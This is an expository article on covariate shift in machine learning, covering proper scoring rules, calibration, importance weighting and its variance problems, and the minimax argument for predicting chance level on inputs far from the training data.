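# Conservative uncertainty under covariate shift: when predicting chance level far from the training data helps

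## Covariate shift, chance-level predictions and how probabilities are scored

Covariate shift occurs when a statistical model's inputs, which statisticians call covariates, follow a different distribution in use than in training, while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. This is a practical problem for classifiers, which take an input such as an image or a medical record and give a probability to each of several possible labels. Deep neural networks make more mistakes under covariate shift and, according to Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, make them with disproportionately high confidence. One proposed remedy is conservative output, which moves the probabilities back toward chance level as training data become scarce, so that a two-class classifier gives probabilities near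 50/50 on inputs unlike its training data. Whether this improves the predictions depends a good deal on how one scores the probabilities.

Write p(x) for the training density, meaning how probable an input x is under the training distribution, and q(x) for the test density, its counterpart in use. Covariate shift then consists of two conditions, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira:

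- p(x) ≠ q(x): the inputs have a different distribution;
- p(y | x) = q(y | x): the probability of each label y, given the input, is the same.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) mentions sample surveys as a typical setting for covariate shift, since the people surveyed may differ from the wider population. Amos Storkey gives a more everyday example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then leads people to smoke less, which changes the distribution of habits but not the risk for someone with a given habit.

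Storkey concludes from this that a model with the correct p(y | x) needs no adjustment. For example, if a person's smoking habits stay the same, changes in other people's habits don't affect that person's risk (passive smoking aside). Covariate shift therefore does harm only through errors the model already had on inputs that are rare in the training data but more common in the test data. The standard correction, which gives extra weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, is meant to reduce these errors.

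### Changed rules and unknown classes

A fall in accuracy is not enough to identify its cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Their method splits such a drop into three parts by cause. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were also hard to predict in West Virginia. It may have people of kinds that were rare or absent in the West Virginia data. Or people with the same recorded characteristics may have different chances of being employed in the two states, which is a change in the label rule, p(y | x), that researchers also call concept shift.

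Real shifts usually combine changes in the inputs with changes in the label rule. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the inputs as prevalent in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, and changes in the label rule as prevalent in tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders change how the recorded variables relate to the label. Conservative output can fail to account for changes in the label rule. If the odds of employment change for a very common kind of person, a classifier that lowers its confidence where training data are scarce will remain confident in its outdated predictions, because it has plenty of training data for that kind of person.

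Inputs that belong to no known class are a different matter again. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, contrast two pictures. One shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the training pictures had dogs on grass. The input is unusual, but "dog" is still the right label, so this is covariate shift. The other shows a fox, and the classifier knows only dogs and cats. Tamang and colleagues count the fox as a changed label rule. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead treats the arrival of new categories, or semantic shift, as an axis of its own, at right angles to covariate shift. The separate axis is the more useful arrangement for present purposes, because no split of probability between "dog" and "cat" is correct for a fox, whereas for the dog in the raincoat a correct answer exists and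 one can score the classifier against it. (The common term "out-of-distribution input", or OOD input, means any input that is unlikely or impossible under the training distribution, and so covers both pictures.)

### Density ratio and support

The density ratio at an input is one of the two densities divided by the other. Kimura and Hino divide the test density by the training density, q(x)/p(x), so the ratio is large at inputs that are much more common in use than in training. Some methods use the inverse, p(x)/q(x), which is small at those inputs.

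The ratio q(x)/p(x) has no finite value where the training density is zero. The support of a distribution helps describe where this happens. It is roughly the set of inputs to which the distribution gives positive probability. With continuous inputs, any single point has probability zero, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the exact definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability.

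Chen and Xia also show that training data cannot confirm the second condition of covariate shift, that the label rule stays the same, outside the training support. The conditional distribution p(y | x) is defined only up to sets of inputs that have probability zero under p. If two label rules agree everywhere on the training support and disagree everywhere else, both fit the training distribution perfectly, and even infinite training data would not distinguish them. Extending the learned rule to inputs outside the support therefore requires an assumption about the world, for instance that similar inputs have similar labels.

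### Scoring a probability

The simplest score is the 0-1 error, which is 1 if the label with the highest probability is wrong and 0 if it is right. Three mistakes in ten predictions give an average of 0.3. The score does not depend on the size of the probability, so a classifier that puts 0.51 on the wrong label scores the same as one that puts 0.99 on it.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and a uniform two-class prediction scores exactly 1 bit whichever label is true. The loss is 0.32 bits if the true label was given a probability of 0.8, and 6.64 bits if it was given 0.01. The loss grows without limit as this probability approaches zero, and is infinite at zero.

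The Brier score is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. For two classes, a prediction of 0.8 on the true label scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a uniform prediction scores 0.25. The worst possible score is 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares the Brier score with log loss for a prediction of 0.99 on an event that fails to happen. The Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum, and the log loss is 4.6 with natural logarithms, or 6.64 bits. Published Brier scores follow two conventions, so they are not always directly comparable. *RCProb* (2026) adds up the squared errors for all classes, which doubles the Brier scores above when there are two classes.

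Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules: their expected value is lowest when one reports the true probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. The expected scores for three possible reports are:

| Probability reported | 0-1 error | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 (coin toss) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.29 |

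The truthful report has the lowest log loss and the lowest Brier score. Its 0-1 error is the same as that of the 0.99 report, which is why *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) classes the error rate as proper but not strictly proper: the true probability minimises it, but so do many other reports. The 0.99 report (bottom row) favours the right side and makes fewer errors than random guessing, yet it has a worse log loss and Brier score than the chance-level report (top row). Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.7 more than halves the log loss without changing which label is ranked first.

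### Two kinds of chance level

"Chance level" can mean equal probability for every class or the class frequencies of the training set. The two are the same when classes are balanced. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) acknowledges that research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs commonly assumes balanced classes, although real data may not have them.

When the classes are unbalanced, the uniform prediction and the class frequencies differ considerably. Suppose 90% of the training examples carry a common label and 10% a rare one. On an input about which a classifier knows nothing, the uniform prediction has a loss of 1 bit whichever label is true. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits if the common label is true and 3.32 bits if the rare one is. If the unfamiliar inputs have the same 90/10 mix, predicting the class frequencies is much better,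 with an average loss of 0.47 bits. If their mix is even, it is worse, with an average loss of 1.74 bits. The two predictions break even when about 73% of the unfamiliar inputs have the common label. Falling back to class frequencies therefore assumes that the mix of labels among unfamiliar inputs resembles the mix in the training data. The uniform prediction doesn't rely on this assumption, but has a higher loss when it holds. The class frequencies also always favour the common label, while the uniform prediction favours neither.

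### Calibrated and useless

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example that about 60 of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6 should occur. A classifier that assigns 0.9 confidence to its predictions on 100 inputs and gets 70 of them right has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

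Suppose a predictor ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1 in the case above. All its predictions fall into one bin, where it assigns 0.9 to the common label and that label is correct 90% of the time, so the gap is zero. The same holds for any class frequencies. A constant output carries no information about the input, so the probability of a label given the output is just the label's overall frequency, which is what the predictor assigns. Such a predictor gives a sick patient and a healthy one the same risk, and Ferrer and Ramos call it "perfectly-calibrated but useless".

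A proper scoring rule detects this defect because its expected value is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, which reflects how well the outputs separate the classes. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) gives the example of two weather forecasters, one who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain and one who gives only 0 or 1 and is always right. If it rains on half of all days, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a log loss of 1 bit a day and the second has a log loss of zero. The constant 90/10 predictor has a log loss of 0.47 bits, the entropy of the class frequencies. Ferrer and Ramos point out that no predictor without access to the input can do better, which makes this value a natural baseline for a real classifier to beat.

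Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should be used as a diagnostic during development, and not to judge how good a classifier is. Even if that conclusion is too strong, calibration error can mislead when predictions are conservative. Nado and colleagues warn in a footnote that it can be very low when a model outputs the uniform distribution and achieves chance accuracy. A method that flattens every prediction could therefore have a very low calibration error after discarding everything it had learned. Calibration also depends on the data distribution. If the rare label rises to 40% among the new inputs, a constant prediction of 0.9 for the common label, which had no calibration gap in training, now has a gap of 0.3, even though the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

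### A two-region example

Suppose the inputs fall into two regions. Region A holds 98% of the training inputs and region B holds 2%, while the test inputs split 50/50. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that differ in their mix of patients but not in how symptoms relate to disease. Here, the training hospital would see almost only adults (A), and the clinic that adopts its classifier would see as many children (B) as adults. The ratio of test density to training density is 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, in region A, and 0.50/0.02 = 25 in region B.

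Suppose the classifier applies the rule it learned in A to B, assigns probability 0.99 to its chosen label there, and is right 60% of the time. Its log loss in B is 2.67 bits, against 1 bit for a uniform prediction. On fresh data from the training hospital, this excess adds only 0.03 bits to the average because B is 2% of the data, and a developer could easily miss it. At the clinic it adds 0.83 bits. If the classifier is instead right 95% of the time in B, its log loss there is only 0.35 bits, and switching to the uniform prediction would raise it to 1 bit. At a confidence of 0.99, the classifier has a lower log loss than the uniform prediction when its accuracy is above about 85%.

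There are arguments both for extrapolating in region B and for expressing uncertainty there. Nado and colleagues hold that a good method should be less confident on inputs that were rare in training or outside the support of the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, show that a uniform prediction is the best protection against the worst case outside the training domain. Storkey's point favors extrapolating, since a classifier with the right label rule needs no correction. The classifier could also keep its predicted labels and lower its confidence. In the case with 60% accuracy, a stated confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.99 would reduce the log loss in B to 0.97 bits and leave the error rate at 40%. A uniform prediction with the label chosen by coin toss would raise the error rate to 50%.

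How much we can know about B depends on the number of training examples as well as the ratio. With 1,000 training examples, 20 lie in B, which is enough for a rough check on whether the rule from A holds there. With 100, only two lie in B, too few to distinguish a rule that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

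## Reweighting the training data, the standard correction

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), test density over training density. Shimodaira proposed the method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and Kimura and Hino set out the short calculation behind it. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss on input x with label y. The average weighted loss over the training distribution is

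E_p[w(x) ℓ(x, y)] = ∫ Σ_y [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x, y) p(y | x) p(x) dx.

The two factors p(x) cancel. Under covariate shift p(y | x) = q(y | x), so what remains is

∫ Σ_y ℓ(x, y) q(y | x) q(x) dx = E_q[ℓ(x, y)],

the average loss over the test distribution. If the ratio is known, labelled training examples are therefore enough to estimate how well a model will do in use, without a single test label.

The cancellation needs p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states this condition as absolute continuity, which means that any set of inputs with probability zero in training must also have probability zero in use. If the condition fails, the weighted average leaves out the test loss outside the training support. The gap can be detected from the average weight over the training distribution, which is 1 when the condition holds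 and 0.7 when 30% of the test inputs lie outside the training support.

In the two-region example, the weights are 0.51 for adults (region A) and 25 for children (region B). Suppose the classifier's rule is right for 99% of adults and 60% of children, and the model is so simple that it must assign everyone the same confidence. Unweighted training sets this confidence at 0.98, which matches the rule's accuracy at the training hospital but gives an average loss of 1.21 bits per patient at the clinic. Weighted training sets it at 0.795 and reduces that loss to 0.73 bits. A model that can assign each region its own confidence reduces it further, to 0.53 bits. With enough data, it does so with or without weights, because multiplying every loss in B by 25 does not change the confidence that minimizes the sum of those losses.

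Weights therefore matter when a model cannot fit every region well at once. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the standard example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line cannot match the whole curve, and the weights determine where it fits poorly. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because no setting of its parameters gives the true p(y | x).

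### Estimating the ratio

The ratio is rarely known in practice, and most methods estimate it directly rather than estimating the training and test densities separately and dividing. One reason is that the division magnifies the errors of both estimates, as Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) warn in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*. Another is that density estimation is a hard problem, and harder than necessary, since the weights depend only on the ratio.

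One way to estimate the ratio of test density to training density is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If it is trained on a pool with equal numbers of each and gives probability c(x) that x came from the test set, the estimated ratio is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Among children, the pool has 50 test inputs for every 2 training inputs, so a good classifier gives c ≈ 0.96 and an estimated ratio of about 25.

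Other methods look for a function r(x) that makes the reweighted training inputs resemble the test inputs. Kernel mean matching does this by comparing averages. No finite number of averages would determine the ratio, so the method compares the two sets in a space of functions rich enough to cover all moments at once. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), from Sugiyama and colleagues' *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2008), minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the test density to r(x)p(x). In practice, it maximises the average of log r(x) over the test inputs while holding the average of r(x) over the training inputs at 1.

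Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error between r(x) and the true ratio w(x). Expanding the square gives an objective that can be minimised without knowing w(x). The cross term is the average of r(x)w(x) over the training distribution, which by the identity above equals the average of r(x) over the test distribution. Kato and colleagues use a version of this method because it only requires solving a system of linear equations.

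With two regions and one weight for each, all of these methods set a region's weight to its share of the test inputs divided by its share of the training inputs. When the inputs are continuous, the methods differ in how they smooth between neighbouring inputs. None of them removes the sampling error. A set of 100 training records contains two children on average, but 27% of the time it contains one, which puts the children's estimated weight near 50, and 9% of the time it contains four, which puts it near 12.5.

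Density-ratio estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe one response, called telescoping density-ratio estimation. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets between training and test, then multiplies the density ratios between neighbouring datasets. A ratio of 10,000 could then be the product of four ratios of 10, each of which is easier to estimate.

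Errors in the estimated ratio also carry over into the fitted model, and Kato and colleagues show that these errors can shrink more slowly than the model's own sampling error as the data grow. To address this, they add a second, flexible model that predicts outcomes for the test inputs, and they use the weighted training data only to correct its mistakes. The resulting estimate converges to the right parameters if either the estimated ratio or the outcome model converges to the truth. However, this guarantee assumes that the ratio is bounded, so it offers little in regions that the training data hardly cover.

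### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, even when the ratio is known perfectly. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of examples when all weights are equal, and falls toward 1 as a single example dominates. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 98 in A and 2 in B. The weights add up to 100, and the two examples in B contribute half of that. The squared weights add up to about 1,276, of which the examples in B contribute 1,250. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000/1,276, or about 8.

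The same quantity governs the error bounds that Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), prove. For a fixed classifier, a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] ln(1/δ)/n),

where M is the largest possible weight and E_p[w²] is the mean squared weight. Dividing n by the mean squared weight gives, in large samples, the effective sample size. In the two-region example M is 25 and the mean squared weight is 12.8. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 1.37, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Without any shift they would come to 0.26. It takes 10,000 examples to bring them below 0.1.

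An upper bound can overstate the error, so Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It applies when the weights are bounded and vary enough, and the candidate classifiers include one that is always wrong. Then, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, the weighted loss of some candidate is off by at least √((E_p[w²] − 1)/(4n)), or 0.17 in the example.

The problem can be much worse with continuous inputs. In *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017) use normally distributed test inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training inputs centred at −1 with a spread that they vary. If the training inputs also have standard deviation 1, the mean squared weight is 2.7. At 0.8 it is 43, and at about 0.71 it becomes infinite, even though the training density is positive everywhere and so meets the support condition.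 Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee for unbounded weights if the mean squared weight is finite, but the error shrinks somewhat more slowly as n grows. In their simulation with two-dimensional normal mixtures, weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly when the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

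They trace such failures to a few extreme points. Suppose both distributions are centred at zero and the test spread is ten times the training spread. The training data cover the middle of the test distribution well, but the most extreme of n training examples has a weight of order n^0.99. With 1,000 examples, its weight is roughly 900 times that of an example at the centre, and its label may well determine which classifier is chosen.

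### Why weighted fits can be confidently wrong

Weighting examples more heavily makes them count as more evidence than they provide. Suppose again that the rule from A is right for 60% of children, and that the model can assign them a separate confidence. If the training data contains two children, there is a 36% chance that the rule is right for both. In that case, maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the observed labels the highest probability, sets the confidence to 1, and the first mistake gives an infinite log loss.

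A common safeguard is to add one imaginary child for whom the rule is right and one for whom it is wrong. If the rule is right for both real children, the unweighted fit then has a confidence of 3/4 in the rule. With weights of 25, the two real children count as fifty, and the confidence rises to 51/52, or 0.98. The log loss among children is then 2.30 bits, against 1.05 bits for the unweighted fit and 1 bit for a uniform prediction. If the rule is wrong for both real children, the weighted fit gives the opposite rule the same confidence of 0.98. Averaged over the possible labels of the two children, the log loss per child is 1.86 bits for the weighted fit and 1.08 bits for the unweighted fit, both worse than the uniform prediction.

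The same thing happens with any penalty or prior that pulls predictions toward chance level, if its strength stays fixed while the weights grow. Relative to the data, the pull is weakest where the data are thinnest. The robust bias-aware classifier instead uses the inverse ratio, p(x)/q(x), to lower its confidence there. Weighting aims at the right target, the test loss, and the two fits would agree with enough children in the training data, but with only two children it mostly amplifies random variation.

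### Flattened, relative and averaged weights

One can trade some of the correction for stability. Flattening raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that λ = 0 gives no weighting and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Relative weights replace the denominator by a mixture of the two densities, q(x)/((1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x)), and so can never exceed 1/λ. With 98 adults and two children, setting λ to 0.5 in both gives:

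| Weights | Adult | Child | Children's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2% | 100 |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 5% | 94 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 5 | 12.5% | 64 |
| Full | 0.51 | 25 | 50% | 8 |

Partial weighting introduces bias because the weighted loss no longer estimates the test loss. For example, children make up half of the clinic's patients, but only full weighting gives them half of the total weight. Capping the largest weights is another popular compromise, but it didn't improve performance in a simulation by Cortes and colleagues. It had no effect until they capped the top 1% of weights, which made performance worse. They got better results by sorting the weights into groups and giving each example its group's average weight.

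Choosing λ is itself a problem. The usual method is cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and measures the loss on the rest. Under covariate shift, the held-out losses must be weighted too. Kimura and Hino show that this makes the estimate almost unbiased, but the weighting also brings back the variance. If one splits 100 records into five parts, at least three contain neither of the two children and so carry no information about children.

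Kouw and colleagues measured the harm from variable weights by drawing 100,000 small training sets and using weighted cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise a linear classifier. The choices were much worse than usual in the tenth of the sets with the most variable weights. A correction based on the average weight, which should be 1, largely fixed this. When a sample's average weight is above 1, its weighted loss is probably too high as well, so the correction subtracts an estimate of the excess.

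Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single λ by fitting linear regressions at λ = 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1, then averaging the fitted models in shares that depend on the data. They prove that if the linear model is wrong, the average does as well in the long run as the best possible combination of those fits. If the model is right, a version with a stronger penalty on variance shifts its shares toward the unweighted fit.

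They then tried the method on American birth records, predicting birth weight in 2024 from models trained on samples from 2016. The table gives the squared error in excess of the best method in each repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a squared kilogram:

| Training records | Averaged over λ | No weighting | Full weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
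| 150 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Averaging did best, but the more informative result is that full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size. In simulations where the linear model was wrong by design, unweighted regression did well when the outcomes were noisy and the samples small, but did relatively worse as the noise fell. These results concern squared error in linear regression, so they are only indirect evidence about a classifier's probabilities.

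### Weights in a learned feature space

Much of the variation in the weights may be unrelated to the label. Suppose the clinic also differs from the hospital in an irrelevant feature, such as the brand of its scanner, which shifts as strongly as age and independently of it. Weighting by age alone would be enough, and 10,000 training examples would then have an effective sample size of 784. Weighting by both features raises the mean squared weight to 12.8 squared, or about 163, and reduces the effective sample size to 61.

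*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to discard such variation automatically. The method learns a small set of features from the labelled training data and trains a classifier to tell training data from test data using those features. It uses the classifier to estimate the density ratio between the two, then fits the predictor with the resulting weights. If the features keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, the weighted loss still equals the test loss, and the error bound for the ratio depends on the number of features instead of the number of original inputs. In experiments on six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants, which included weighting in the original space and learning features without weighting.

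The condition on the features is hard to meet when training data are scarce in part of the input space. A symptom that matters only for children may look useless in data that are 98% adults, and the feature learner may drop it. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this lost information in their general bound, because dropping relevant information can make the label rule differ between training and test even if it was the same for the original inputs. Their main convergence results assume that no relevant information is lost and that the ratio is bounded above and below.

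### When unweighted training is optimal

For some models, weighting only makes the estimates worse. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study parametric models that contain the true p(y | x). Shimodaira had already shown that, for such models, no weighting beats unweighted maximum likelihood as the sample size goes to infinity. Ge and colleagues extend this to finite samples above a certain size and to all possible methods. They show that unweighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no other method has a substantially smaller worst-case error over the possible true parameters.

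The error they measure is the excess log loss on test inputs, over and above the loss of the true model. For n training examples it is of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n.

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for training and test inputs. I_S measures how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and I_T measures how much an error in each parameter raises the loss on test inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up the resulting increases in loss.

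This expression contains no density ratio, and the result doesn't require the ratio to be bounded. In one of their examples, logistic regression, the training inputs lie on the surface of a sphere and the test inputs lie on the same sphere moved a distance r to the side. The two surfaces meet only in a set of probability zero, so the support condition fails completely and there is no ratio to weight by. Maximum likelihood still works, with an excess loss of order (d + r²)/n up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is possible because the logistic formula has the same parameters on both spheres, so if the formula is right, parameters estimated from the training labels also apply to the test sphere, where there are no labels.

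An optimal method can still have a large error. In the two-region example with a separate parameter for each region, the trace is 0.51 + 25, or about 25.5, compared with 2 if there were no shift. The shift therefore multiplies the best possible method's excess loss by nearly 13. If the training distribution gave region B zero probability, region B's parameter would have no Fisher information and the theorem would not apply.

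Ge and colleagues show that when the model class is wrong, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters however much data it gets, while the weighted version converges to the best parameters in the class. Their error bound for weighting requires a bounded density ratio. Their proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only a specially constructed case, so their argument for weighting is less general than their argument against it.

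It seems premature to apply Ge and colleagues' theorem to large neural networks, because it requires enough examples to pin down every parameter, and large networks often have more parameters than training examples. For logistic regression, the sample size they prove sufficient grows with the fourth power of the dimension, though they concede that this may not be tight. They suggest that the theorem increasingly applies to large networks because models with enormous numbers of parameters can come close to any true label rule. But a flexible model can contain the truth and still have to compromise between regions when data are finite. They also cite work by Ma and colleagues on kernel methods, a flexible family without a fixed number of parameters, where unweighted training is provably suboptimal under covariate shift.

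### What weights do in deep networks

A different problem with deep networks is that weights may have little effect on them. A large network can usually classify every training example correctly. Once it does, it can keep lowering its log loss by scaling up its outputs, which makes every prediction more confident. Earlier theory for linear networks had shown that the decision boundary then converges to the one with the largest margin, as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

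Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared. They then compared 17 weightings, using the majority vote of nine runs for each. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Individual runs with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

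L2 regularisation, which limits the scaling-up by penalising large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, while down-weighting them had none. With BERT, a language model, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to settle, although people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights may therefore still matter when training stops early, by an amount that depends on when it stops. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained these observations formally, based on how gradient descent favours large margins.

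These experiments weighted whole classes, which corrects for a change in label frequencies, but covariate shift requires weights that depend on the input. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with similar results and then tried to create a covariate shift. Vo merged cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle", changed the proportions within each merged class between training and test, and weighted the training images to compensate. The design is sensible because the exact weights are known. However, the weighted network, the unweighted network and a control network trained without any shift all had a test accuracy of about 0.503, which is chance level for two classes. Vo concedes that the dataset may have been unsuitable. Since even the control failed to generalize to the test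 images, the result is not evidence for or against weighting.

The theory gives a better reason to doubt reweighting. If a network fits every training example perfectly, its weighted training loss is close to zero whatever the weights are, so the loss gives almost no information about where the network is wrong. The network's confidence keeps growing as training continues. Byrd and Lipton cite earlier observations that log loss on held-out data often starts to rise during this phase, even as the error rate continues to fall.

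### Regions without labels

All of these methods need some labelled examples in the region that matters. A sample of 100 training records contains no children 13% of the time. Every adult then has a weight of 0.51, and the weighted loss contains no term for children. A model with a separate confidence for children would have the same training loss whether that confidence was 0.99 or 0.5.

The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, is misleading here. It is 100, the best possible value, because the weights are all equal, whereas two children in the training sample would have lowered it to 8. The average weight of 0.51 shows that half of the test distribution is missing from the sample, but only if the true ratio is known. KLIEP fixes the average at 1, and many implementations rescale the weights to do the same, which removes this warning. The unlabelled test inputs would still show that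 half of the clinic's patients are children, but not which labels they should get.

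## The worst-case argument for predicting chance level

A classifier with no labels from a region can extrapolate what it learned elsewhere or predict chance level. Which has the lower loss depends on how confident the classifier is and how often it is right. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its chosen label probability q and is right a fraction a of the time. Its average log loss in bits is

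−a log₂ q − (1 − a) log₂(1 − q),

while a uniform prediction always costs 1 bit. Setting the two equal gives the break-even accuracy:

a = log₂[1/(2(1 − q))] / log₂[q/(1 − q)].

For the Brier score, the break-even condition is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = 0.25, which simplifies to a = (q + 0.5)/2. The break-even accuracy is halfway between 50% and the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Break-even accuracy, log loss | Break-even accuracy, Brier score |
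|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 99% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 75% |

A classifier can therefore be quite overconfident and still beat chance. The Brier threshold never exceeds 75%, but the log-loss threshold approaches 100% as confidence does, because log loss puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Chance is also easier to beat when there are more classes. With ten classes, a classifier that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly matches chance in log loss at 50% accuracy. At a confidence of 0.99, it needs 66% accuracy to match chance.

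The worst-case argument is for a developer who knows nothing about the accuracy in the new region. A developer who knew that accuracy could state it as the confidence, which is at least as good as either of these options.

### A game against nature

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) use the argument to motivate SNGP, a neural network design whose confidence falls with distance from the training data. They divide the possible inputs into a training domain, where the model learns the label probabilities from data, and everything outside it, where they assume nothing, so any label probabilities are possible.

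They then treat prediction as a game. The model states its probabilities, and an opponent called nature chooses the true label probabilities outside the training domain so as to make the expected loss as large as possible. The model wants the minimax prediction, the one whose worst expected loss is smallest. With K classes, the solution is

p(y | x) = p_learned(y | x) · P(x inside) + (1/K) · P(x outside).

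Suppose there are two classes and the model gives them probabilities q and 1 − q at an input outside the domain. Under log loss, the worst case is that the less probable label is correct, which gives a loss of −log₂ min(q, 1 − q). The smaller probability is at most 1/2, so this loss is at least 1 bit, and it equals 1 bit only when q = 1/2. Choosing the label at random can't make the worst case any worse, because the expected loss is then an average of the losses for the two labels. With K classes, some label has probability 1/K or less, so the same reasoning gives a minimum of log₂ K bits. Inside the domain the label distribution is fixed, so one can minimise the average loss there separately from the worst-case loss outside.

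Liu and colleagues prove a more general lemma for Bregman scores, a family that includes log loss and the Brier score. If r is the reported distribution and t the true one, the expected score is

S(r, t) = Σ_k [(r_k − t_k) ψ′(r_k) − ψ(r_k)],

where ψ is a strictly convex function. Taking ψ(u) = u log u gives log loss, and ψ(u) = u² − 1/K gives the Brier score summed over classes. (The paper calls ψ concave, but both of its examples are convex, and the lemma needs convexity.) The lemma states that, when nature may choose any label probabilities, the uniform distribution is the unique minimax prediction for every such score.

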